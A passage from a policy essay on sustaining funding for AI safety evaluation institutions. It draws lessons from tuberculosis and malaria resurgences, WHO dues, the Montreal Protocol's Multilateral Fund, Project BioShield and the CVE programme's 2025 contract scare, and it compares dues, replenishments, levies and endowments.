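Supervised treatment may not deserve all the credit, because hospitals, shelters and jails were also trying to improve infection control. The success of the rebuilt programme also does not prove that the original cuts started the epidemic. The Daily Beast's *How New York Beat Its TB Epidemic* summarises Reichman's later view, from a 2001 book, that HIV was the proximate cause and the withdrawal of funding was the root cause. It may be more accurate to say that the cuts removed a margin of safety that the city needed when HIV arrived. Doctors did not identify AIDS until 1981, so nobody could have allowed for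 it in the 1978 budget. Upkeep is valuable partly because it protects against problems that nobody has foreseen, and an estimate based only on the known danger omits that value.

The return on upkeep is less dramatic in an ordinary year. In *The return on investment of TB contact tracing in New York City*, Goldwater, Harris and colleagues (2026) estimated that the city's contact tracing in 2013 prevented 64 cases and saved about $1.95 in later costs for each dollar spent. Staff identified 3,250 people that year who had been near a patient. The estimate depends on how many infected contacts would otherwise have become ill, but it is still a better guide to what spending buys in a quiet year than the cost of the worst epidemic in decades.

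### Seventy-five returns of malaria

One city's experience cannot show how common this sequence is. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, identified 75 events in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s, in which malaria increased again after control measures had reduced it. They counted an event only if the increase lasted more than a single year or season. To find every documented case, they searched PubMed, Web of Knowledge, Scopus and the WHO's databases in August 2011 for articles in English, French or Spanish that used "malaria" with terms such as "resurgence" or "re-emergence", and checked the articles' reference lists. They kept 208 of the 927 separate records they found.

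Two reviewers then classified every cause that anyone had suggested for each event. Writers had attributed 68 of the 75 events at least partly to a weakened control programme, 44 to conditions that help malaria spread, such as migration or new farmland, and 24 to technical problems such as resistance to drugs or insecticides. The counts total more than 75 because most events had several suggested causes.

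Lack of money was the most common reason given for the weakening. The paper's abstract attributes 39 of the 68 cases to it and the main text 37, a difference that hardly matters. UCSF, where some of the researchers worked, used the higher number in its press release, *Malaria Resurgence Directly Linked To Funding Cuts*, and stated that weakened programmes had caused the resurgences. However, Cohen and colleagues had only counted the causes that earlier writers gave, without testing whether those writers were right.

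| Country | What stopped | Malaria before | Malaria afterwards | Other suggested causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | American supplies of the insecticide DDT, leaving a shortfall of over 30% in 1965–66 | About 100,000 cases in 1965 | 6 million cases in 1976 | Resistance to DDT, probably secondary |
| Thailand | Foreign aid, phased out in 1970 | 1.7% of blood samples positive in 1969 | 8.0% within six years | People moving to and from infected areas |
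| Swaziland (now Eswatini) | Much of the funding, with staff cut from 36 to 7 by the end of the 1960s | No longer seen as a public health problem in the 1950s | Epidemics with thousands of cases | Sugar plantations and migrant workers |
| Sri Lanka | Insecticide spraying, in 1964 | 17 cases in 1963 | 538,000 cases in 1969 | Weak surveillance and movement for mining and farming |

In Thailand and Swaziland, funders withdrew because malaria had declined. India could neither buy nor make enough DDT once the American commitment had ended. Its resurgence was enormous but stayed below the estimated 100 million cases a year it had had early in the century. Sri Lanka stopped spraying because the WHO's eradication plan called for it once transmission seemed to have ended. The plan relied on surveillance to catch new cases, and Sri Lanka's was too weak.

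A programme can also weaken even when its budget is not cut. Writers attributed 32 of the 75 events to complacency or poor management. Mauritius, for instance, relaxed testing and mosquito control once it was officially certified malaria-free, and the disease returned after a natural disaster.

The way malaria spreads helps explain why some cuts do great damage and others very little. Cohen and colleagues base their account on the basic reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection would cause in a population with no immunity and no control measures. If that number is five, a programme has to prevent more than 80 per cent of new infections for malaria to decline. If it prevents 85 per cent, each infection causes 0.75 others, so cases fall. If a cut reduces its effectiveness to 75 per cent, each infection causes 1.25 others, and cases increase more than ninefold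 over ten rounds of infection. A cut from 95 to 85 per cent would only have slowed the decline. In this simple model, the harm depends much more on how close the programme was to the threshold than on the size of the cut, whereas Reichman wrote that disease rises in proportion to the loss of resources.

### What the malaria count leaves out

Cohen and colleagues searched only for resurgences, so their review cannot show how often governments cut a malaria programme and nothing bad happened. Most known resurgences, 68 of them, followed some weakening of the programme, but a funder would rather know how often weakening leads to a resurgence. The rate would be 85% if 80 programmes weakened over the period, but only 10% if 680 did.

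One piece of evidence in the paper suggests less risk. Of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, only four appear among the later resurgences. Taiwan was one of the successes, even though its natural conditions favoured malaria and it had depended on foreign donors. But a country that has eliminated a disease is in a stronger position than one that has only suppressed it, and the comparison does not show how many of the other 46 kept paying for surveillance.

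The evidence about causes is also thin. The reviewers found 273 suggested causes but judged that only 45 were backed by in-depth analysis. Of those 45, weakened programmes accounted for 27, conditions favourable to malaria for 15, and technical problems for three, the same ranking as in the full set. Writers may have had their own reasons for naming one cause over another, and Cohen and colleagues note that people who work for a national programme may be reluctant to blame it. The paper discloses that several members of the research team worked for the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which received money to support malaria programmes. A funder can reasonably conclude that cuts are risky while the underlying danger remains, but cannot use the review to estimate the probability of harm.

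### How AI tests and records decay

AI tests can lose their value while unused because the models they measure keep improving, whereas a malaria programme that has kept its sprayers and insecticide can often use them again. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a system has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The best score rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. An institute that stopped using the puzzles between those months would have missed most of their useful life.

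A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. On a test with 100 questions, chance alone can easily move a score near 92 per cent by two or three points, so evaluators could miss a real difference between two models. Safety tests can saturate too. If a model fails to complete a fairly easy simulated cyberattack, evaluators have some reason to think it could not carry out a harder real one. Once every new model completes the simulation, evaluators lose that reassurance and need a harder test to find out what the models can do.

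Tests also contain mistakes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and its June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. While the best model can answer only five questions in 100, a few wrong entries in the answer key barely affect its score. When a model can answer all 100, ten wrong entries reduce its score to 90, and evaluators may mistake the gap for a weakness in the model. A specialist has to recheck the problems to find out. An institution that pays to create a test but not to maintain it is likely to keep the mistakes.

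Staff and trusted contacts leave as well. If an institute loses a fifth of its staff each year and cannot replace them, about half will remain after three years. Working relationships disappear faster, since each depends on two people. If the institute's testers and their contacts at AI companies each have an 80 per cent chance of staying each year, about a quarter of the original pairs will remain after three years. A written agreement may survive, but somebody new has to learn whom to call about an unreleased model and what the company is willing to share.

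Rebuilding a team takes time as well as money. Fujiwara and Frieden recall that the New York tuberculosis programme's own doctors and nurses carried out medical examinations on new recruits to avoid the usual delay of several months. An AI institute would probably be rehiring after a new scare, when companies and other governments would want the same people.

A gap in an incident database may be permanent. Companies delete records, witnesses change jobs and developers withdraw old models, so investigators may be unable to reconstruct an event several years later. They could fill part of the gap from news reports, but these would cover conspicuous harms more often than near misses.

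### Where the disease comparison fails

Spraying a house kills mosquitoes, but testing a model makes it safer only if a developer or government acts on the result. Ending the tests would not make the model itself more dangerous. CAISI's assessments had little influence on American decisions in the summer of 2026, so a short interruption in its testing then might have done little immediate harm. The centre would still have lost experience and access it could need later. AI incidents can also increase simply because AI is used more, so a rise after a cut would be weaker evidence against the cut than a return of malaria after spraying ends.

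The other important difference is that malaria has a roughly fixed natural level. Cohen and colleagues describe a resurgence as a return to an equilibrium that depends on local ecology, mosquitoes and living conditions, which usually change slowly. In Garki, Nigeria, a control project reduced the share of people with malaria to less than 5 per cent, but the share returned to around 50 per cent after the project ended. Officials could see from earlier figures how bad a resurgence might be. Old methods also often worked again. Madagascar, for example, regained control of malaria by resuming DDT spraying. Drug resistance makes the contrast less clear, since New York's tuberculosis was harder to treat in 1992 than in 1978, but the city still controlled it largely by making sure that patients took their drugs.

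AI capability has no known baseline that it would return to if safety work stopped. An institute that stops work for three years will face models its old tests were not designed for, perhaps including agents that act on their own for days. It may have to build new tests instead of restarting the old ones, with new staff who have not seen how the models changed in the meantime.

The same rapid change makes some cuts less harmful than they first appear. If most of a test suite would have become obsolete within three years, an institute loses little by dropping the old tests. It loses much more if it dismisses the people who could write the next ones, lets its access to companies lapse or stops recording incidents. When money is short, keeping those people, that access and the incident records should take priority over running every existing test.

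## Choosing how the money arrives

To keep its experts, its access to companies and its incident records through several quiet years, an AI institute needs an income that lasts at least as long. That depends on who can stop paying, and how soon. A minister who approves a grant every year can also cancel it every year, while an institution that lives on the return from its own capital doesn't need anyone's approval.

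Shared institutions mostly use one or more of six funding arrangements: yearly voluntary contributions, assessed contributions, replenishments, money that a legislature appropriates years ahead, levies, and endowments. One way to compare them is to ask how each would fund an evaluation suite that costs $10 million a year, the same as CAISI's budget. Governments could easily find that sum once, but finding it every year for a decade is difficult.

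### Yearly pledges

A voluntary contribution is money that a funder may give or withhold each time, often for a purpose the funder chooses. For example, the director of the evaluation suite might ask ten governments every year for $1 million each. Any of them could stop at its next budget without breaking a promise.

The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries adapt to climate change, gathers pledges at the annual UN climate conference. In November 2026 it received new pledges of $50.2 million, about a sixth of its annual target of at least $300 million, according to UA.News' *Climate fund raised only $50.2 million at UN conference*. Spain pledged more than half of that, and Germany, Ireland, Belgium, Portugal and Estonia pledged the rest. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Italy and Australia announced no pledges. If the evaluation suite raised the same share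 of its target, it would have about $1.7 million for the year.

Yearly pledges need no treaty or new law, so a young institution can start with them quickly, and an unexpected supporter can join at any time. But when funders choose what their money is for, they tend to leave gaps. A government worried about biological weapons may pay for tests of that danger while nobody pays to recheck the old answer keys, and the director cannot use the test money for the rechecking.

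### Membership dues

An assessed contribution is a membership fee set by an agreed formula. Members vote on a common budget and the formula determines each member's share, so a government that wants a smaller bill has to persuade the others or leave.

The WHO is trying to return to this model. Premium Times' *WHO says finances stabilised after restructuring, funding shocks* reports a May 2026 statement by its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, that the WHO relied entirely on dues when it began in 1948, but that by 2017 dues paid for only 20 per cent of its base budget. That budget covers the WHO's regular work but not polio eradication, emergency appeals and some programmes it runs with other bodies. In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the base budget, by 2030–31 at the latest.

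The plan depends on repeated votes, because members approve the dues again with each two-year budget. In May 2025 they accepted a second consecutive rise of 20 per cent, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*. Together, the two rises increase dues by 44 per cent. Tedros wants further rises in 2027, 2029 and 2031. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* puts dues at 17 per cent of the base budget for 2024–25, well short of half.

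The share of the WHO's budget covered by dues will rise in 2026–27, partly because the WHO cut its planned budget for those years from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Dues of $1 billion, for example, would cover 19 per cent of the larger budget and 24 per cent of the smaller one. A director who reports only the share can therefore make a shrinking institution look more secure.

The American withdrawal from the WHO tested how binding the dues were. President Trump gave a year's notice in January 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) reports that the withdrawal was completed on 22 January 2026. Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* reports that the United States owed $260.6 million in dues for 2024–25 and that the Biden administration had promised another $490.3 million in voluntary funding.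 The WHO confirmed that the dues remained unpaid, in breach of legal agreements. Think Global Health reports that 46 other members also did not pay their 2025 dues within the year, though the United States owed three-quarters of the unpaid amount.

Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* puts the resulting gap at roughly $600 million to the end of 2025. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* reports that the WHO eliminated almost 3,000 positions, or 22 per cent of its staff, in the first half of that year. Tedros's figures, quoted in Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*, are lower, at 1,241 lost posts and 1,162 staff who had left or were leaving through retirement and similar routes.

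By May 2026 Tedros expected to have money for 90 per cent of the reduced base budget, and he credited the financing reforms with limiting the damage. He has an interest in saying so, but the remaining members did agree to pay a fifth more in dues in the middle of the crisis. *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* (Chakamba, 2025) reports that they pledged an additional $170 million in voluntary money on the same day. Dues did not stop the largest payer from leaving, but they gave the other members an established way to decide together how to respond.

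Ten equal members would each owe $1 million a year for the evaluation suite. If one left and the others did not make up the difference, the director would have to cut $1 million from annual spending, which would be difficult but manageable. Losing a member with a much larger share could do far more damage.

### Three years at a time

A replenishment is a fundraising round, held every few years, in which members pledge money for the years until the next round. The evaluation suite would need $30 million in each three-year round. Its director could then offer staff three-year contracts, which is hard to do with yearly pledges.

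Governments set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to help developing countries carry out the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. They have refilled it every three years since. According to the Multilateral Fund, the treaty's members decide the total based on a report by an expert panel. For 2027–29, they ordered the report a year ahead, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*. In May 2026, the panel first estimated the need at $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* gives a later range of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion.

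In November, the members agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 57 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate and 28 per cent less than the record $965 million that KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports for 2024–26. Only $360 million of the new total comes from new contributions. The other $335 million is unspent money the fund already had.

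The unspent money had weakened the case for a large round months earlier. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes talks in Bangkok at which Australia and the United States said the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums unspent, and the United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union asked for estimates based on past spending. China, Indonesia and others wanted a total that matched the panel's figures. The panel conceded that it had been optimistic to assume 19 countries would soon ratify the treaty's latest amendment.

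The lower total therefore doesn't by itself show neglect. The Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate, while EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short of growing needs. Leftover money covered almost half of the next period, so it worked as a reserve, but donors also treated it as a reason to pay less. An institution that wants to carry money forward should agree with its donors beforehand on how much it may keep and for what.

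A large funding round can also leave the central office short of money. The treaty's secretariat has a separate trust fund, with a budget of about $5.8 million for 2027. The secretariat's head warned in Bangkok that, without changes, the trust fund's cash would fall below its required reserve by 2031. The members responded with modest savings, such as trying four-day meetings instead of five-day ones for one working group. They could not agree on how to add atmospheric monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, and financing was one of several points in dispute. Payers who replenish an AI fund should make sure the total includes the small team that maintains the common tests and records, because projects in individual countries will have more obvious advocates.

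### Ten years at once

A legislature can also appropriate money for many years in a single law. After the 2001 terrorist attacks, the American government wanted vaccines and treatments against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Drug companies had little reason to develop them because hardly anyone else would buy them. Under Project BioShield, the government promised to buy products that were up to eight years from delivery, a limit Congress later raised to ten.

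According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, published in June 2014, Congress appropriated $5.593 billion in advance for fiscal years 2004 to 2013. The American health department could commit no more than $3.4 billion in the first five years, according to its page *Project BioShield Funding*. The limit protected the later years from early overspending, but it also guaranteed that a large balance would remain in the account, where later Congresses could notice it.

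Congress did notice it, and took back or moved $2.291 billion, or 41 per cent of the original sum. Only $25 million of that went in the first five years, all of it cancelled outright. Congress took the remaining $2.266 billion between 2009 and 2013 and spent nearly all of it on related work that served the same broad purpose. About $1.8 billion went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office that helps companies develop the same kinds of product, $304 million to basic research and $137 million to pandemic influenza.

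When the ten years ended, Congress returned to yearly appropriations and gave BioShield $255 million for 2014. It had authorised up to $560 million a year on average, and the health department had committed about $330 million a year over the previous decade. These figures overstate the drop, because Congress also gave BARDA $415 million directly that year, the same amount it had moved out of the BioShield account in each of the three previous years.

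The Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress might stop funding the programme altogether because there had been no attack with such weapons in the United States since 2001 and it was hard to say how much safer the programme had made anyone. A budget committee might encounter the preparedness paradox in this form. The slow pace of past spending could also justify a smaller sum, as donors argued about the Multilateral Fund twelve years later.

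A ten-year appropriation for the evaluation suite would be $100 million, before inflation. If a legislature took money back in the same proportions and at the same times as Congress did from BioShield, the suite would lose $0.4 million in its first five years and $40.5 million in the next five. If it spent $50 million in the first half of the decade, it would have about $9 million for the second half, less than one year's costs. The comparison is harsh because Congress took money that BioShield had not committed, and a suite that commits its money promptly leaves less to take. Shorter terms could also protect the funding. The Congressional Research Service observed that a longer advance made later transfers more likely, and suggested more than one year but less than four as a possible compromise.

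### Levies and user fees

A levy is a compulsory charge on firms that create the need for an institution or benefit from it. A legislature sets the rate, and firms pay until the legislature changes the law. A levy of 0.01 per cent on $100 billion of AI developers' revenue would raise $10 million, of which a developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay $2 million.

A firm pays a user fee for a particular service. The US Food and Drug Administration charges companies for reviewing their new drugs, and vaccine makers contribute to the WHO's influenza network, from which they benefit. If developers submitted 50 models a year to the evaluation suite, it could charge $200,000 for each. But its income would depend on the number of customers, and its managers would have a reason to please developers who could choose another tester. A levy avoids this problem because a developer owes the same amount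 whether or not it likes its results.

A levy could give a discount to developers whose safeguards perform well in tests. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that insurance can similarly encourage prevention by offering lower premiums to countries that invest in it. But the rate would have to rise for everyone else, or the suite would lose income whenever safety improved.

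An international network cannot tax anyone, so each member government would have to enact its own levy and promise to pass the proceeds on. Lawmakers would also have to define AI revenue, which is difficult when a company includes a model in a general office subscription. These are good reasons to start drafting a levy long before anyone needs the money.

### Endowments

An endowment is invested capital whose yearly return pays the running costs. The evaluation suite would need an endowment of $250 million to spend $10 million a year at a rate of 4 per cent. Trustees would manage the capital, and ministers and companies would not get a yearly chance to stop the funding. The Crop Trust uses an endowment to support collections of crop seeds, which need care for as long as people grow food.

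An AI test suite may not need to last forever, and a permanent endowment requires payers to put up 25 years' costs at the start, which is a lot to ask. If they expect to need the suite for only ten years, they can let the trustees spend the capital as well as the return. A fund of about $81 million that earns 4 per cent a year can pay out $10 million at the end of each of ten years and finish empty. That is less than a third of the price of the permanent endowment, and payers who change their minds about the suite's value do not have to work out how to get the capital back.

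Neither sum allows for inflation. If costs rise by 2 per cent a year, a permanent endowment has to earn about 6 per cent to keep supporting the same work. The salaries of people who can test advanced models may rise faster than 2 per cent.

### Two bad periods

The six mechanisms protect against different problems. Two problems seem likely enough to plan for: the public and ministers could lose interest in AI safety for three years, or AI developers' revenue could fall by 40 per cent.

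| Mechanism | Who can stop the money | What payers must agree for $10m a year | Three-year loss of interest | 40% fall in AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly voluntary contributions | Each funder, every year | $10m each year | Income can fall from the first year | Gifts from AI companies fall |
| Assessed contributions | Members together at a budget vote, or one by leaving | $10m a year, divided by formula | Income mostly holds, but increases are hard to win | Little direct effect |
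| Replenishment | Each member when the round comes | $30m every three years | One round is likely to come in the bad years | Little direct effect |
| Ten-year appropriation | The legislature, by passing a new law | $100m once | Income holds unless the legislature takes back the balance | Little direct effect |
| Levy | The legislature, by changing the law | 0.01% of $100bn | Income holds unless firms win a repeal | Income falls to $6m |
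| Endowment | Nobody, though trustees can lose money | $250m once | No direct effect | Income falls if the capital is in technology shares |

If the suite's funding is replenished every three years, a three-year loss of interest will always include one round. If that round shrinks by 28 per cent, as the Multilateral Fund's did, the suite's income falls from $10 million a year to $7.2 million. The suite receives $21.6 million over the three quiet years if the round comes at the very start, and almost the full $30 million if it comes near the end. In the second case, the lower income continues after interest has returned.

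Longer funding terms make it less likely that a renewal falls when concern is low. Any given three-year period has a 60 per cent chance of including a renewal on a five-year cycle, and a 30 per cent chance on a ten-year cycle. But a bad result also lasts for the whole term. A long term is therefore most valuable if payers sign it while they are still worried, and an institution that has to negotiate in a quiet year may do better to accept a short one.

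The levy has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on ministers' interest but a 40 per cent fall in developers' revenue would cost the suite $4 million a year, even if the models remained just as dangerous. Lawmakers can fix this by setting the total developers must pay at $10 million a year, shared in proportion to revenue, instead of setting the rate. After such a fall, the rate would rise automatically to about 0.017 per cent. A fixed total also prevents a boom from giving the suite far more money than it can use well, which the history of unspent balances suggests is also a danger.

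Endowment trustees can soften a fall in a similar way. If the capital drops from $250 million to $200 million, 4 per cent of it drops from $10 million to $8 million. If the trustees instead spend 4 per cent of the average value over three years, the first year's income is $9.3 million, and the director has time to adjust. It would be a mistake to hold much of the capital in AI companies' shares, since the endowment could then shrink at the same time as those companies' donations.

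A mix of funding sources is safer than most single sources. If dues cover half of the suite's $10 million cost and a simple levy covers the other half, a 40 per cent fall in AI revenue leaves the suite with $8 million. If members instead stop paying half of their dues, it has $7.5 million. It drops to $5.5 million only if both happen.

### Signing while people are worried

How long a government will commit itself depends on how alarmed it is when it signs. Suppose its share of the cost of the evaluation suite is $1 million a year, and it values the suite at $3 million a year when it is alarmed and $0.8 million when it is calm. It will sign for ten years while it is alarmed, but once it is calm it will not renew for even one.

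Suppose the decade has three alarmed years and seven calm ones. By the government's changing valuations, the ten-year promise gives it $14.6 million of benefit for $10 million. It would have been $1.4 million better off dropping out in the calm years, but only if the suite could restart at no cost whenever alarm returned, which is unlikely once staff and records have been lost.

Fan and colleagues explain the underfunding of pandemic preparedness partly by time preference, the tendency of people and governments to value immediate rewards over later ones. In an emergency, preparedness seems to offer an immediate reward, and ministers give up little at the time by promising money for the following years. To save that money, later ministers would have to break a commitment rather than simply not renew the funding.

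BioShield fits this account. President Bush proposed it in January 2003 and signed the ten-year appropriation that October, about two years after the attacks. By 2014 the Congressional Research Service thought that a similar advance might be harder to obtain than in 2003, though it attributed this to the state of the budget rather than a loss of fear. In January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO's members set up the working group that designed their dues plan. They adopted its recommendations in full the following year, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*.

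Governments sometimes agree to pay more even when they are not alarmed. The Multilateral Fund secured its record $965 million in 2023, in an ordinary round with expert estimates and a date known years in advance. The WHO's members approved the 2025 rise in dues three years after adopting the plan that called for it. Alarm seems most useful for changing the rules, such as creating a formula or a regular round, because good rules can keep raising money after the alarm has passed.

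The Pandemic Fund, which governments created after Covid-19 to pay for preparedness, relies on voluntary pledges rather than binding commitments. It therefore has to keep asking donors for money as memory of the pandemic fades, whereas BioShield did not need a new appropriation for ten years. A firmer commitment would not have cost much compared with what donors were already spending. Fan and colleagues estimate that international support for the health response to Covid-19 came to $91.6 billion from 2020 to 2023, or about $23 billion a year, and that preparedness needs an investment of around $10 billion a year.

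The Pandemic Fund's promises are weaker than BioShield's because Congress could commit American money by itself, whereas no parliament can commit another country's. Binding terms for an international fund therefore need a treaty or several matching national laws. But the Pandemic Fund's promises come from more than one government, so a single legislature cannot empty it as Congress partly emptied BioShield. For an AI institution, it may be most practical to start with pledges and have each member put its share in a multi-year national budget while ministers are still willing.

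### What the AI promises of 2026 are worth

The White House accord that AI companies signed in 2026 is the easiest of the year's commitments to reverse. It is voluntary, so a company can stop complying when its leaders or competitors change, without a vote in any legislature. The accord may improve what individual companies do in the meantime, but it doesn't fund a shared evaluation suite.

The British government's new money is somewhat firmer. Besides the £120 million for the AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. A later Chancellor could cut either sum in a Budget without having to repeal a law specific to the institution. The institute's existing settlement to 2029/30 is probably safer than the extra £120 million, because it is already divided into yearly amounts that managers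 can plan around. The government has also created the lab and the National Agentic Security Unit, and enlarged the institute, in the same period of alarm. If their funding ends at about the same time, the three may have to compete for renewal.

The American bill to establish CAISI in law would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress could still appropriate less than the bill authorises. In 2014 it appropriated 46 per cent of the yearly average it had authorised for BioShield. At that rate, CAISI would get about $9 million of the bill's $20 million a year, slightly less than it already receives.

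Illinois has gone further by requiring AI developers to undergo audits starting in 2028. Developers will then need auditors even when concern about AI is low, unless legislators pass another law to remove the requirement. In this respect it resembles a user fee. However, lawmakers could delay the requirement, or Congress could override it with a federal law. It will also help a shared suite of tests only if auditors use those tests and pay towards their upkeep. The tests' maintainers have until 2028 to make them good enough that auditors want to use them, and to agree a price.

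None of these promises pays for a suite that several governments own together. The ten members of the International Network could use the present alarm to agree on a formula for dues or a first three-year funding round, even if the amounts are small. Raising the amounts in a later emergency would be easier than creating the formula in a quiet year.

### Review clauses and expiry dates

Secure money can protect an institution that does poor work. If the evaluation suite is funded for ten years, its managers can let the tests become outdated without losing funding, and the funders may not find out until they need the results. Yearly votes at least give the managers a reason to worry. This objection to asking governments to bind themselves is largely right when the money comes without conditions.

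BioShield shows that a programme can have a long-term income without promising it to any one supplier. In November 2004 the health department awarded the first BioShield contract, worth $879 million, to VaxGen for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a required development milestone, and the department ended the contract in 2006. The Congressional Research Service reports that VaxGen kept only about $2 million, which it had spent on security improvements the department required. The rest of the money remained in the account for other products. An AI fund could likewise guarantee that somebody will maintain common tests for ten years, while letting the payers replace the institute that does it.

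Either a review clause or an expiry date makes such control possible. Under a review clause, payers examine the work on a set date and the money continues unless they vote to stop it, whereas under an expiry date the money stops unless they vote to continue it. The difference matters most in a quiet period, when the work gets little attention and the default outcome is likely to stand. Review clauses are therefore better suited to the staff, incident records and access that take years to rebuild, and expiry dates to individual tests, which may soon be obsolete.

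An expiry date for the whole institution is still useful if it leaves time to react. Payers might commit $50 million for five years and hold the renewal vote at the end of the third. If they vote against renewal, the suite still has $20 million and two years to find new payers or close in an orderly way. If the vote comes in the final month, one reluctant member can demand concessions from the others by threatening to let the money run out.

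A review also needs a question that payers can answer. A bill before Congress in 2014 would have required the Department of Homeland Security to review whether the agents on its list still posed a material threat to national security. Agents that no longer did would have lost their place in BioShield, which could buy products only against listed threats. Payers for an AI test suite could use near misses and results with safeguards off to judge whether the danger behind each test is still material. They could separately ask whether the institute had done the work well. Poor work would be a reason to change the managers or the institute, but only a fall in the danger would be a reason to stop testing for it.

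Reviews can also encourage wasteful spending. The Multilateral Fund's donors looked closely at unspent money, and a director who expects the same scrutiny may rush to spend leftover funds on whatever is available before the review. Payers can prevent this by letting the suite carry forward an agreed amount, such as six months' costs or $5 million, and subtracting anything above that from their next contributions.

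Endowments need the most care on this point because their funders have already handed over the capital. The founding documents should name an outside reviewer and specify what happens if the reviewer finds that the suite no longer serves its purpose. They might require the trustees to move the capital to another institution doing the same work, or return it to the donor governments. Founders will find it easier to agree on these terms at the start, before anyone's job depends on them.

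## Surviving the loss of the largest payer

Good terms protect an institution when its payers gradually lose interest, but they help less when one payer supplies most of the money and leaves for reasons of its own. In 2025, for example, the American government came within a day of letting its contract for the world's main catalogue of software flaws expire, and it stopped paying for a global network of measles laboratories. Neither institution had another payer ready to take over.

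### One contract for the world's software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, or CVE, gives each publicly known software flaw a standard identifier, so that companies, governments and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The programme dates from 1999, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026), and more than 530 organisations can now assign identifiers within their own areas. The funding, however, is not widely shared. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the centre of the system under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI).

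On 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a vice-president of MITRE, warned the CVE programme's board by letter that the contract would expire the next day. A board member recalled in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025) that the letter leaked almost immediately. MITRE explained in KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) that the website would stay up and the old records would remain on the code-sharing site GitHub, but nobody would add new entries after 16 April. The programme would have lost the ability to name new flaws, which is most of what its users need from it.

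CISA extended the contract that evening. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* reports that CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to continue it until 16 March 2026.

Accounts of the cause differ. Barsoum thanked CISA for finding "incremental funding", which suggests money had been short. A week later, CISA said the problem had been administrative and unrelated to funding, according to CERT-EU's *CVE*, a post from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. An official later blamed a delay caused by a broad contract review. The review coincided with wider cuts, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) notes that the administration had just cancelled more than $28 million of MITRE's other contracts.

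In both accounts, no one had decided that software was becoming safer. The need for the catalogue has grown since then, partly because AI tools are finding more flaws. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026 and that forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of the year.

### Rival schemes, then a quieter contract

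Several alternatives became public within days of the warning. Some of CVE's board members announced a CVE Foundation, a non-profit that would take over the programme and end its dependence on one government. They could move quickly because they had spent a year planning it. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and Alexander Jäger, an engineer at Google, introduced a decentralised numbering system called GCVE. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, unveiled a European vulnerability database, although CERT-EU points out that this was not a response to the crisis. An EU directive that entered into force in January 2023 had required the database, and work was well under way.

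CISA, the original payer, then returned. The CVE Board's January minutes (2026) recorded that there would be no "funding cliff" in March and that planning extended well beyond then. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to unnamed sources, CVE appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said that the programme used to compete for leftover money. He now seemed to prefer working with the existing programme to replacing it.

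The improvement is plausible but difficult to verify. One board member has repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE has refused each time, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request has also gone unanswered. CISA's acting director says the programme is fully funded, but without the contract the board cannot tell how much money the programme will receive, for how long, or on what terms CISA could end the contract. The board is advisory, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

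A law could give the programme firmer support. Two House Democrats proposed one as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, but the House Rules Committee did not select it for a vote in July 2026. The programme is also about to lose an experienced advocate inside its funder. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the tracking of software flaws, will start a new job in November.

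The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, has asked other governments to help fund and govern CVE. In September 2025, CISA promised to consider varied sources of funding. Nearly a year later it was still the programme's only federal sponsor, and finding a second payer seems to have become less urgent once the first resumed funding. This is panic and neglect on a smaller scale, with the funding model neglected. A director who wants more payers should probably ask them for signed commitments during the scare, even if the old payer looks likely to return.

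### Seven hundred measles laboratories

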